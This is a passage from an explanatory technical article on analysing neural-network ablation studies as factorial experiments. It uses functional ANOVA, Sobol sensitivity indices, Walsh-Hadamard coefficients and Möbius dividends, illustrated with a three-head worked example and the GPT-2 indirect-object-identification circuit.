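# Ablation as a factorial experiment: functional ANOVA and interactions among neural network components

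## What does it mean to treat ablated components as factors?

In an ablation, a researcher switches off or replaces one part of a trained neural network, runs the network again and records how the output changes. In a factorial experiment, an older method from statistics, an experimenter tests combinations of several conditions to learn what each condition does and whether its effect depends on the others. A study that ablates more than one part of a network can take the same form. Each part is a condition with two settings, intact and ablated, and the outputs form a table. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits this table into the contributions of single parts and the contributions of combinations, which statisticians call interactions.

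### The network and the intervention

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total to which these parts add their outputs the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own result. A final step converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

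A component is any part of the network on which a researcher can intervene, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) also counts finer units, such as single directions in the residual stream, and treats the choice of units as an experimental hypothesis because the network's computation may not divide into those units.

Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the output it computes on a given input) with a value that removes its normal contribution. That value may be zero, an average, or an activation from another input, and the choice affects the results. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on a second, chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The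 Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but substitutes the saved Louvre activation at one component. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", that component is involved in processing the landmark. Both prompts are in English and about a location, so patching a component that handles only those shared features should have no effect.

Many of these studies measure output by the logit difference, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of one chosen wrong answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to study GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on unfinished sentences about two people. In one sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends at "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John". The logit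 difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so a difference of 4.0 on one sentence means the model gives the right name about 55 times the probability of the wrong one, and a difference of zero means it gives both names the same probability. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the model's behaviour on this task to 26 heads, the IOI circuit (for indirect object identification). Three of the 26 are "name movers", which copy the right name to the output.

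### Factors, levels and runs

In experimental design terms, each component under test is a factor with two levels, intact (0) and ablated (1). A run is one forward pass with a given combination of levels, recorded in a list called the mask. With three heads A, B and C, the mask (1, 1, 0) ablates A and B and leaves C intact. Y(S) is the output measure when exactly the components in the set S are ablated, so Y(AB) is the measure under the mask (1, 1, 0) and Y(none) is the measure for the intact model. Published values of Y(S) are usually averages over many prompts, all run with the same mask.

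Each component has two levels, so m components allow 2<sup>m</sup> masks, and a full factorial experiment runs them all. That is 8 masks for 3 components, 1,024 for 10, and about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues needed to compare that circuit with the whole model under every possible knockout, but they called the search computationally intractable and used samples instead. The same design can be used for factors other than neural components. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies it to three features of a prompt, each with three levels, which makes 27 conditions. That paper uses "main effect" for a change measured from the baseline with nothing else altered, whereas here the term means an average over the states of the other components.

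### An example with three heads

With only three heads, we can write out the whole table. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Heads A and B do the same job and back each other up, and both depend on information from head C. The last column adds up the changes from ablating each head alone.

| Ablated heads | Mask (A, B, C) | Y(S), logit difference | Prediction from single ablations |
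|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 4.0 | |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 3.5 | |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 3.8 | |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | |
| A and B | (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| A and C | (1, 0, 1) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| B and C | (0, 1, 1) | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| A, B and C | (1, 1, 1) | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Researchers looking for the parts of a model that matter to a task typically start by patching one component at a time, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. This fills in only the first four rows of the table, which show that ablating A changes the output by −0.5, B by −0.2 and C by −2.0. On this evidence, C is the important head and B hardly matters, since ablating it removes only 5 percent of the logit difference. If the effects added, ablating both A and B would leave a logit difference of 4.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name, but the table shows 1.0, or odds of less than 3 to 1.

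The sweep makes no arithmetical mistake. It measures the effect of A in one situation only, with everything else intact. The change from ablating one component while the others stay in a stated combination of levels is a simple effect, and A has four of them:

- −0.5 with B and C intact (from 4.0 to 3.5)
- −2.8 with B ablated and C intact (from 3.8 to 1.0)
- −0.2 with B intact and C ablated (from 2.0 to 1.8)
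- −1.1 with B and C both ablated (from 1.9 to 0.8)

B masks most of A's effect, which grows more than fivefold when B is ablated. Ablating C shrinks A's effect, because A can only pass on what C delivers. This is why ablating A and C together does slightly less damage than their separate effects suggest, leaving performance at 1.8 rather than the predicted 1.5. C's simple effect in the intact model is misleading too. It is −2.0 there but −0.2 once A and B are both ablated, because nearly all of C's influence runs through those two heads.

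In the bottom row, where all three heads are ablated, the additive prediction misses by only 0.5, compared with 2.3 when only A and B are ablated. The error is smaller because departures from additivity in opposite directions partly cancel. A researcher who tested only the ablation of all three heads would be too confident that their effects are additive.

The effects of ablations can fail to add even in a network whose components all add their outputs to one stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues show in *The Hydra Effect* that the logits are linear in the layer outputs, as long as the scaling factor of the final normalisation step stays fixed. But this linearity applies only to outputs the model has already computed. Ablating a head changes the input to every later component, so those components add different outputs to the sum.

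*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats the 26 heads of the IOI circuit as one block and the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small as another, which gives two factors and a table of four rows. Ablating the other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated. Whether the 118 heads help or harm the model on this task therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact.

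### Where the idea comes from

Ronald Fisher developed the factorial experiment in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. In a 1926 paper on field trials, he argued against the standard advice to vary one thing at a time. When an experiment varies several factors together, every plot provides information about every factor. Only this kind of experiment can show whether, for example, nitrogen helps a crop more when the crop also gets phosphate. His colleague Frank Yates worked out the designs and their arithmetic in a 1937 monograph. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to software. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studies four optional parts of a coding agent and rejects the one-at-a-time design because it cannot separate a part's main effect from its interaction with another part. The full factorial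 design has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations.

Biologists have encountered this problem too. A neuroscientist who damages one region of an animal's brain may see little change in behaviour if another region can perform the same function. Geneticists who delete genes from yeast find pairs where the cell survives losing either gene but dies without both. They call this synthetic lethality, and only a double knockout reveals it. A and B in the table above interact in a similar but milder way.

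The discovery of self-repair, in which later components make up for part of an ablation, made the matter pressing for language models. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads of GPT-2 small at once to check that they had missed no copies. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They labelled the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the knockout "backup name movers", and guessed that they arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

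In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They ablated the model's layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's activations with activations from other prompts. They measured every later layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer before and after each ablation. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together made up for roughly 70 percent of the lost contribution, so a single ablation there shows only about 30 percent of what the layer had been contributing.

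Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the missing row for the IOI circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their runs, ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together had 1.9 times the effect of the individual ablations added up.

That figure is for eleven heads as a group, and the heads differ. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each backup's simple effect with the name movers intact and again with them ablated. Ablating head 2 in layer 10 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the first condition and by 0.31 in the second, as the name "backup" suggests. Another head hurt the task in the intact model and helped it once the name movers were ablated. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect in both conditions. So the label doesn't reliably indicate whether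 a given head interacts with the name movers.

Researchers now dispute what happens inside the model during self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components oppose others all the time, and that ablation only releases this opposition rather than activating a backup. They changed an important neuron's signal in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of downstream units changed. For 68 of 81 such units across four models, the contribution changed linearly with the signal, whereas a backup that activates only after a failure should show no change and then a jump. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI circuit also responded linearly. They had chosen the 81 units for their readable links to true and false answers, so the proportion may not hold for components in general.

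Other recent results fit a graded picture. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small open model, makes the net backup response grow while suppression from other heads fades towards zero. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families, even when nothing is ablated. But GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism cannot be what protects the IOI circuit.

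Interactions arise under either account. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference and a second component always subtracts half of what the head adds. Ablating the second component raises the output by 1 if the head is intact and by nothing if the head is ablated, even though neither component's rule has changed. A table with two levels per component would record that dependence but couldn't show which account is right, because a straight line and a sudden step can both pass through the same two points. Distinguishing them requires intermediate levels, which Ahmad and colleagues added.

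## How is a table of ablation results split into main effects and interactions?

A full table gives each component one simple effect for each combination of the other components' states. Head A in the example has four, ranging from −0.2 to −2.8, and with ten components each would have 512. Functional ANOVA condenses these into a single average effect per component and treats the spread around that average as interaction with other components.

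The effects are computed from averages over masks, so the researcher must first choose a probability for each mask. In the example, all eight masks are equally likely, which means each head is ablated independently with probability 1/2. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the effects depend on the probabilities chosen. With the same rule, a typical run would ablate about 13 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, which is far from the state in which GPT-2 small normally works.

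### Averaging and subtracting

The eight outputs in the example add up to 18.8, so their mean is 2.35. This is the constant term.

To find the main effect of A, we average over B and C at each level of A. The four runs with A ablated average 1.775, and the four runs with A intact average 2.925. Subtracting the overall mean leaves −0.575 for "ablated" and +0.575 for "intact". The difference, ablated minus intact, is −1.15, which is also the average of A's four simple effects. The same steps give −0.95 for B and −1.45 for C.

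Ablating one head at a time gave −0.5 for A, −0.2 for B and −2.0 for C. C still has the largest average effect, but by a much smaller margin. B's average effect is nearly five times its effect in the intact model, because half of the masks ablate A, and B matters far more when A is ablated.

To find the interaction between two heads, we hold their states fixed and average over the third head. The two runs with both A and B ablated gave 1.0 and 0.8, an average of 0.9. The mean and the two main effects predict 2.35 − 0.575 − 0.475 = 1.3 for this combination. The average is 0.4 lower, so the interaction term of A and B is −0.4 when both are ablated. It is also −0.4 when both are intact, and +0.4 when only one of them is ablated.

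The interaction between A and B is easier to read as the change in A's effect when B is ablated. Averaged over C, ablating A changes the output by −0.35 when B is intact and by −1.95 when B is ablated. The difference, −1.6, is the averaged second difference for A and B. For A and C it is +1.0, since ablating A has a much smaller effect when C is already ablated, and for B and C it is +0.8.

The three-way interaction measures how much the interaction between two heads depends on the third. The second difference for A and B is −2.3 with C intact and −0.9 with C ablated, so the third difference is +1.4. With C ablated, A and B still compensate for the loss of each other, but there is less to compensate for.

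Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, write the rule for any number of inputs as a recursion. Let T be a group of components, and let M<sub>T</sub> be the average output when the components in T stay at stated levels and all others vary. The term for T is then

f<sub>T</sub> = M<sub>T</sub> − (the sum of f<sub>U</sub> over every smaller group U inside T, including the empty group).

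The empty group's term is the overall mean, M<sub>none</sub>. Expanding the recursion for a pair gives a sum with alternating signs, f<sub>AB</sub> = M<sub>AB</sub> − M<sub>A</sub> − M<sub>B</sub> + M<sub>none</sub>. With both heads ablated, this equals 0.9 − 1.775 − 1.875 + 2.35 = −0.4, as before.

Adding up all the terms gives the exact value in every row of the table. For the run with A and B ablated and C intact, the main effects alone predict 2.025, the pair terms lower this to 1.175, and the three-way term brings it to the observed 1.0. The exact fit is not evidence that the network is built this way, because eight terms can reproduce any eight numbers.

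### Why there is only one such split

Without further conditions, many sets of terms add up to the same table. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) give the example of x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, which can be split into x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, or equally well into −x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>2</sub> + 2). If x<sub>1</sub> = 1 meant that a head is ablated, the head's main effect would be positive in the first split and negative in the second.

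The usual remedy is a zero-mean condition, which requires each term to average to zero over any one of its factors, whatever the levels of the others. The terms computed above meet this condition. For example, when A is ablated, the AB term is −0.4 or +0.4 depending on B, so it averages to zero over B.

Only one split meets this condition, because any two sets of terms that meet it and add up to the table must be identical. Averaging over all three heads removes every term except the constant, so the constant in each set equals the table's mean. Averaging over B and C removes every term that involves B or C, leaving the constant and the term for A. Since the constants agree, the terms for A must agree too. The same argument applies to B and C, then to the pairs, and finally to the triple.

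The argument requires the factors to be independent. The average over B must use the same weights whether A is intact or ablated, which independent fair coin flips guarantee. The argument fails if the sampling scheme tends to ablate A and B together, and dependent factors need a different method.

Independence also makes the terms orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. This is because at least one of the two terms involves a factor that the other lacks. For example, the AB term involves B, but the A term doesn't. When A is held fixed, the A term is constant and the AB term averages to zero over B, so their product also averages to zero.

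Ilya Sobol' (1990) proved in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* that an integrable function can be split in this way into "summands of different dimensions". In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol′ (2001) adopted the name "ANOVA-representation" for this decomposition, defined it by the zero-mean condition and recovered each term by integration. The inputs in that paper vary continuously from 0 to 1. An ablation table fits this setting if we count a component as ablated whenever its input exceeds one half.

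### Three scalings of the same interaction

With two equally likely levels, the zero-mean condition forces the values of each term to be equal in size and to differ only in sign. A single number is therefore enough to describe it. Let x<sub>A</sub> be +1 when A is ablated and −1 when it is intact, and likewise for B and C. The whole table then becomes a regression equation:

Y = 2.35 − 0.575x<sub>A</sub> − 0.475x<sub>B</sub> − 0.725x<sub>C</sub> − 0.4x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>B</sub> + 0.25x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>C</sub> + 0.2x<sub>B</sub>x<sub>C</sub> + 0.175x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>B</sub>x<sub>C</sub>

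Textbooks on experimental design usually report 2b, which they call the effect, instead of the coefficient b. The effect is the average of the runs where the product of the codes is +1, minus the average of the runs where it is −1. The averaged differences in the worked example are on a third scale, 2<sup>k</sup>b for a term with k factors.

| Term | Coefficient b | Textbook effect 2b | Averaged difference 2<sup>k</sup>b | b² | Share of variance |
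|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.575 | −1.15 | −1.15 | 0.331 | 24.0% |
| B | −0.475 | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0.226 | 16.4% |
| C | −0.725 | −1.45 | −1.45 | 0.526 | 38.2% |
| AB | −0.400 | −0.80 | −1.60 | 0.160 | 11.6% |
| AC | +0.250 | +0.50 | +1.00 | 0.063 | 4.5% |
| BC | +0.200 | +0.40 | +0.80 | 0.040 | 2.9% |
| ABC | +0.175 | +0.35 | +1.40 | 0.031 | 2.2% |

2b and 2<sup>k</sup>b are equal for a single head, so it is easy to miss that two papers use different scales. They differ by a factor of two for a pair and four for a triple. The ABC interaction looks almost as large as the main effect of C if we compare averaged differences (1.40 and 1.45), but its coefficient is less than a quarter of C's.

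The averaged difference and the coefficient are both valid measures of an interaction. The averaged difference measures how much one head's effect depends on the others, in units of the logit difference, while the coefficient measures how far the term moves a typical output from the mean. If a paper reports "an interaction of 0.8" without naming the scale, readers can't recover either quantity.

### Shares of the variance

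Because the terms are orthogonal, the variance of the outputs is the sum of the variances of the terms. When we square the sum of all terms and average over the masks, the products of different terms average to zero and only the squares remain. Each term's variance is b², and in the example these add up to 1.375, the variance of the eight outputs.

This decomposition goes back to Wassily Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), which studied the variance of statistics that average one function over all subsets of a given size from a sample. As *Notes on U Statistic* (2024) explains, he fixed some of the function's arguments, averaged over the rest and showed that the resulting variances are sums of non-negative terms. For a function of two arguments, the variance is 2δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>, which is two equal main-effect terms plus one interaction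 term.

The two main-effect terms are equal because Hoeffding's function is symmetric in its arguments and all its inputs have the same distribution. Attention heads aren't interchangeable, so each needs its own term. The *Hoeffding decomposition* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the modern version, with uncorrelated terms built from alternating sums, and attributes the name to the 1948 paper.

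Dividing each piece by the total variance gives its share of the variance, which Sobol′ calls a global sensitivity index. *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices* (2012) uses the term "Sobol' indices" for certain sums of these pieces, each of which measures something different about a component.

The first-order index of A counts only A's main effect, 0.331 of 1.375, or 24 percent. The total index adds every interaction that involves A, which gives 0.331 + 0.160 + 0.063 + 0.031 = 0.584 after rounding, or 42 percent. The total indices of B and C are 33 and 48 percent. The three total indices add up to more than 100 percent because each interaction is counted once for every head in it.

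A superset index adds up all terms that contain a whole group of components. Fumagalli and colleagues credit it to a 2004 paper by Giles Hooker. For a single head it equals the total index, so A's is also 42 percent. For A and B together it includes the AB and ABC terms, which sum to 14 percent. This sum is zero only if A and B do not interact in any state of C. The total index for the pair is much larger, at 62 percent, because it includes every term that involves either head.

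Sobol′ also gives a formula that relates the total index to actual ablations. With two equally likely levels, the total variance of A is a quarter of its average squared simple effect. The squares of A's four simple effects average 2.335, so its total variance is 0.584. Its first-order variance is a quarter of the square of its average simple effect, (−1.15)²/4 = 0.331. The two variances are equal when a component has the same effect in every state, and they differ more as its effect varies more between states.

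The first-order piece and the total can differ greatly in a real network. In the IOI experiment of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the 118 heads outside the circuit had simple effects of −1.44 and +1.08. If both states count equally, the average effect is only −0.18. The first-order piece is then about 0.008, while the total is 0.405, so a ranking by main effects would discard heads that matter a good deal in either state.

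Sobol′ warned that ranking inputs by first-order indices is insufficient when these add up to much less than 1. In one of his examples, the inputs include two chemical elements whose separate indices are small but whose joint index is large, because most of the effect comes from compounds that contain both. In the three-head example, the first-order indices add up to 79 percent. Leaving out all interactions would lose the other 21 percent of the variance, while leaving out only the three-way term would lose 2 percent.

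The total index is also the right measure for deciding whether to leave a component out of the experiment. If B stays intact in every run, the four remaining rows have to approximate all eight. When the two levels are equally likely, the mean squared error of this approximation, as a share of the variance, is twice B's total index. That is 66 percent for B, a head whose ablation worsens the intact model's performance by only 0.2. Sobol′ proves that, in general, this error can't fall below the total index, whatever value the dropped input is fixed at.

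### What the shares leave out

Squaring the coefficients removes their signs, so a head that helps the task has the same variance share as one that hurts it by the same amount. This matters more for interactions, because the sign often distinguishes two components that can replace each other from two that work only together. The table below gives invented outputs for an extreme case of each.

| Ablated heads | Heads that can replace each other | Heads that need each other |
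|---|---|---|
| neither | 4 | 4 |
| first only | 4 | 0 |
| second only | 4 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column either head is enough, and in the right-hand column both are necessary. In both columns, each head has a main effect of −2, and the variance of 3 is split equally among the two main effects and the interaction. Every Sobol' index is therefore the same for the two circuits. The averaged second difference is −4 when the heads can replace each other and +4 when both are necessary, so it does distinguish the circuits. In the running example, A and B have a negative interaction, while A and C, where one depends on information from the other, have a positive one.

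A negative interaction does not always mean that two components back each other up. In the earlier example, a head adds 2 to the logit difference and a second component subtracts half of what the head adds. Relative to the output with both ablated, the output is 1 with both intact, 2 with only the second component ablated and 0 with only the head ablated. The second difference is 0 − 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, the same sign as for a pair of backups, although the second component never takes over the head's job. The main effects distinguish the two cases, because ablating a backup lowers the output on average, whereas ablating this component raises it by an average of 0.5. A study that reports only variance shares omits the signs of both the interaction and the main effects.

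Averaging can also hide a change of sign. The AB interaction is negative whether C is intact or ablated, so the average of −1.6 is a fair summary. If the interaction had been −2 with C intact and +2 with C ablated, the average would have been zero, and only the three-way term and the superset index would have shown that A and B interact.

### The same numbers as a Fourier transform

In computer science, the coefficients b are called Fourier or Walsh-Hadamard coefficients. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studies language models by masking many parts of the input at once, and describes the output as a function of which parts are kept. Any such function has one Fourier coefficient for every group of parts. The coefficient for a group T is the average, over all masks, of the output multiplied by +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the parts in T and by −1 if it keeps an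 odd number.

For A and B this means adding the four outputs where the two heads are in the same state, subtracting the four where they differ, and dividing by eight:

(4.0 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.8 − 3.5 − 3.8 − 1.8 − 1.9) / 8 = −0.4

This is the coefficient b for the AB interaction, and the other coefficients match in the same way. The sign pattern is the product of the codes x<sub>A</sub> and x<sub>B</sub>, so the Fourier transform and the regression are the same calculation. Coding intact as +1 and ablated as −1 reverses the signs for single heads and triples but not for pairs. The match with ANOVA holds only when all masks are equally likely, since unequal weights change the ANOVA terms but not the transform.

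Yates devised a quick way to do this arithmetic by hand. We list the outputs in the order none, A, B, AB, C, AC, BC, ABC and take them two at a time, writing down the four sums and then the four differences (the later value minus the earlier one). The differences are A's four simple effects. Repeating this step twice, each time on the new list, gives 18.8, −4.6, −3.8, −3.2, −5.8, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4, and dividing by eight gives the mean and all seven coefficients. Computer scientists call this scheme the fast Walsh-Hadamard transform. With m components it takes m passes, which require negligible compute compared with the 2<sup>m</sup> runs of the network.

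The Fourier reading also connects ANOVA to measures from other fields. Butler and colleagues list several conversions, including one for a component's "influence", which is the sum of the squared coefficients of every group that contains it. This is the total index before division by the variance, and it equals 0.584 for A. They also include the Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory of how much a player adds on average to a random coalition. For A it is 1.15, the main effect with its sign reversed, because the Banzhaf value measures the effect of adding a player, while ablation removes a component. They give −2 times the coefficient for Banzhaf interactions of every size, which appears to be a misprint. That factor is right for a single component, but a pair needs +4 and a triple −8 to give the averaged difference.

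Butler and colleagues applied the transform to attention heads as well as to inputs. They set many combinations of heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They did this separately for layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. Each group has 96 heads, too many for a full table, so they fitted decision trees to a sample of masks and computed the trees' coefficients. Interactions made up a markedly larger share of the squared coefficients in the deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions among heads in the same layer.

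Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so their interactions must arise later in the network, and little of the network remains after layers 30–32. Some of the interactions may come from measuring accuracy. An answer changes from right to wrong only when the combined damage crosses a threshold, which creates interactions even among heads whose effects on the logits add. The shares describe the fitted trees, and they apply to the model only to the extent that the trees predict its accuracy under masks they were not fitted to. When Butler and colleagues used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to remove, the pruned model answered more test questions correctly than one pruned with a purely additive fit.

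## When do ANOVA interactions equal Möbius dividends?

A researcher can test whether heads A and B back each other up with only four runs: neither ablated, A ablated, B ablated, and both ablated, with everything else intact. In the running example, these runs give 4.0, 3.5, 3.8 and 1.0, so ablating both heads does 2.3 more damage than the two single ablations combined, an interaction of −2.3. The ANOVA of all eight runs gave −1.6. Both figures are correct, and a paper could report either as "the interaction of A and B", but the first describes A and B while C is intact and the second averages over C's two states.

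### Dividends of the three-head example

The four-run figure is a Möbius dividend. For a group of components S, the dividend m(S) combines the outputs of every run that ablates only members of S:

m(S) = the sum of (−1)<sup>|S|−|L|</sup> Y(L) over every group L inside S, including S itself and the empty group.

Here |S| is the number of components in S. The run that ablates all of S has a plus sign, the runs that spare one member have a minus sign, and the signs keep alternating down to the intact model. The dividend of a single head is therefore its simple effect in the intact model: −0.5 for A, −0.2 for B and −2.0 for C. The pairs and the triple are

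- m(AB) = 1.0 − 3.5 − 3.8 + 4.0 = −2.3
- m(AC) = 1.8 − 3.5 − 2.0 + 4.0 = +0.3
- m(BC) = 1.9 − 3.8 − 2.0 + 4.0 = +0.1
- m(ABC) = 0.8 − (1.0 + 1.8 + 1.9) + (3.5 + 3.8 + 2.0) − 4.0 = +1.4

We can recover the output of any run by adding the dividends of every group inside the ablated set to the intact output. For A and B, this gives 4.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 2.3 = 1.0. Fumagalli and colleagues note that dividends are the only numbers with this property, and also give their game-theory name, "Harsanyi dividends". The triple's dividend is large because the single and pair dividends alone would give −0.6 for the run with all three heads ablated, while the network scores 0.8.

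### From dividends to averages

To relate the two kinds of interaction, let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 when component i is ablated and 0 when it is intact. (The regression equation for the ANOVA used +1 and −1.) The table then becomes

Y = 4.0 − 0.5x<sub>A</sub> − 0.2x<sub>B</sub> − 2.0x<sub>C</sub> − 2.3x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>B</sub> + 0.3x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>C</sub> + 0.1x<sub>B</sub>x<sub>C</sub> + 1.4x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>B</sub>x<sub>C</sub>.

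In general, Y is the sum over all groups T of m(T) times the product of the x<sub>i</sub> in T.

Now suppose that each component i is ablated independently with probability p<sub>i</sub>. We replace every x<sub>i</sub> by (x<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) + p<sub>i</sub>, which changes nothing, and multiply out. The triple term produces eight products, one of which is 1.4p<sub>C</sub>(x<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>)(x<sub>B</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>). The AB term produces −2.3(x<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>)(x<sub>B</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>). No other term contains this pair of brackets, so its total coefficient is −2.3 + 1.4p<sub>C</sub>. The same bookkeeping for any group S gives

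D(S) is the sum, over every group T that contains S, of m(T) times the product of p<sub>j</sub> for each j in T but not in S.

Each bracket averages to zero, so the products of brackets meet the zero-mean condition. Only one way of splitting the table meets that condition, so D(S) times the product of its brackets is the ANOVA term for S. D(S) is also the averaged difference, because ablating a component raises its bracket by 1, whatever p is.

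With every probability at one half, the formula gives −2.3 + 0.5 × 1.4 = −1.6 for A and B, as expected. For A alone it gives −0.5 + 0.5 × (−2.3 + 0.3) + 0.25 × 1.4 = −1.15, which is the main effect from the ANOVA. The table below gives the formula's results at four common values of p.

| Group | p = 0 (intact reference) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (fully ablated reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
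| A | −0.50 | −0.69 | −1.15 | −1.10 |
| B | −0.20 | −0.41 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| C | −2.00 | −1.95 | −1.45 | −0.20 |
| AB | −2.30 | −2.16 | −1.60 | −0.90 |
| AC | +0.30 | +0.44 | +1.00 | +1.70 |
| BC | +0.10 | +0.24 | +0.80 | +1.50 |
| ABC | +1.40 | +1.40 | +1.40 | +1.40 |

B and C look almost additive when measured from the intact model but have one of the largest interactions in the table when measured from the fully ablated model, even though the network is the same in every column.

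### The cases where they agree

The ABC row is constant because no larger group contains the triple, so the formula has only one term and the averaged difference equals the dividend for any choice of probabilities. The same is always true for the group of all components under test, although it does not hold for regression coefficients.

For a smaller group, the ANOVA interaction equals the Möbius dividend when the dividends of all larger groups are zero. If a network had pair interactions but none among three or more components, each pair's interaction would be the same in every state of the other components, so averaging over those states would not change it. The main effects would still differ from the single-ablation effects, because a component's main effect also includes part of its interactions with other components.

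An averaged effect and a dividend can also be equal by coincidence. Suppose we ablate C in 50 percent of runs and B in 9.375 percent. A's average effect is then exactly −0.5, the same as in the intact model, because its negative interaction with B cancels its positive interactions with C and with B and C together. So a match between an averaged effect and a dividend doesn't prove that higher interactions are absent.

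The remaining case is p close to zero. The formula contains only the probabilities of components outside S, so keeping C intact is enough to measure m(AB), however often A and B are ablated. How small p must be depends on the number of components. In the IOI circuit, which has 26 heads, each pair belongs to 24 triples and 276 groups of four. At p = 0.1, all 24 other heads are intact in only 8 percent of runs. At p = 0.01, they are intact in 79 percent, but the triples still have a combined weight of 0.24. At p = 0.5, the larger groups could easily outweigh the pair's own dividend, so the two measures can differ much more in a real circuit than in the three-head example.

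Random sampling at a tiny p is also a poor way to find a pair's dividend. If each head is ablated independently with probability 0.01, A and B are ablated together on average once in 10,000 runs. Running the four masks directly takes far less compute.

At the other extreme, as p tends to 1, D(S) becomes the same alternating difference measured in the fully ablated model, which Fumagalli and colleagues call the co-Möbius transform. When p = 1/2, D(S) is the Banzhaf interaction index, which extends the Banzhaf value to groups. In *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions among the inputs of language models, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) write this index as a sum of dividends, each multiplied by one half for every component beyond those in S. This is the conversion formula with p = 1/2.

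The dividends also give the Shapley interaction index, which extends the Shapley value, another game-theoretic way of sharing out credit. This index weights a dividend with k extra components by 1/(k + 1). That weight is the average of p<sup>k</sup> when p is uniform between 0 and 1, so the Shapley index is the average of D(S) over the whole range of p, from the table's first column to its last. The index is −1.03 for A. For A and B it is −1.6, the same as the Banzhaf index, because D(AB) is linear in p.

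### Baseline, marginal and conditional ANOVA

Fumagalli and colleagues show in Corollary 1 that the ANOVA component of a group, evaluated at a given point, is the Möbius transform of a certain game. This holds for any distribution of the inputs, even a dependent one, and seems to contradict the preceding example. If ANOVA terms are always Möbius transforms, how can −1.6 and −2.3 differ?

Whether ANOVA interactions equal Möbius dividends depends on the game used to compute the dividends. A game is a table with one value for every group of inputs. Here, the value for group S is M<sub>S</sub>, the average from the ANOVA recursion with S held at the chosen point. The table below compares this game with the raw ablation results when the chosen point is the fully ablated model and p is one half.

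| Group S | Raw table: Y(S), others intact | Game: S ablated, others averaged |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 2.350 |
| A | 3.5 | 1.775 |
| B | 3.8 | 1.875 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.625 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| A and C | 1.8 | 1.300 |
| B and C | 1.9 | 1.350 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 0.800 |

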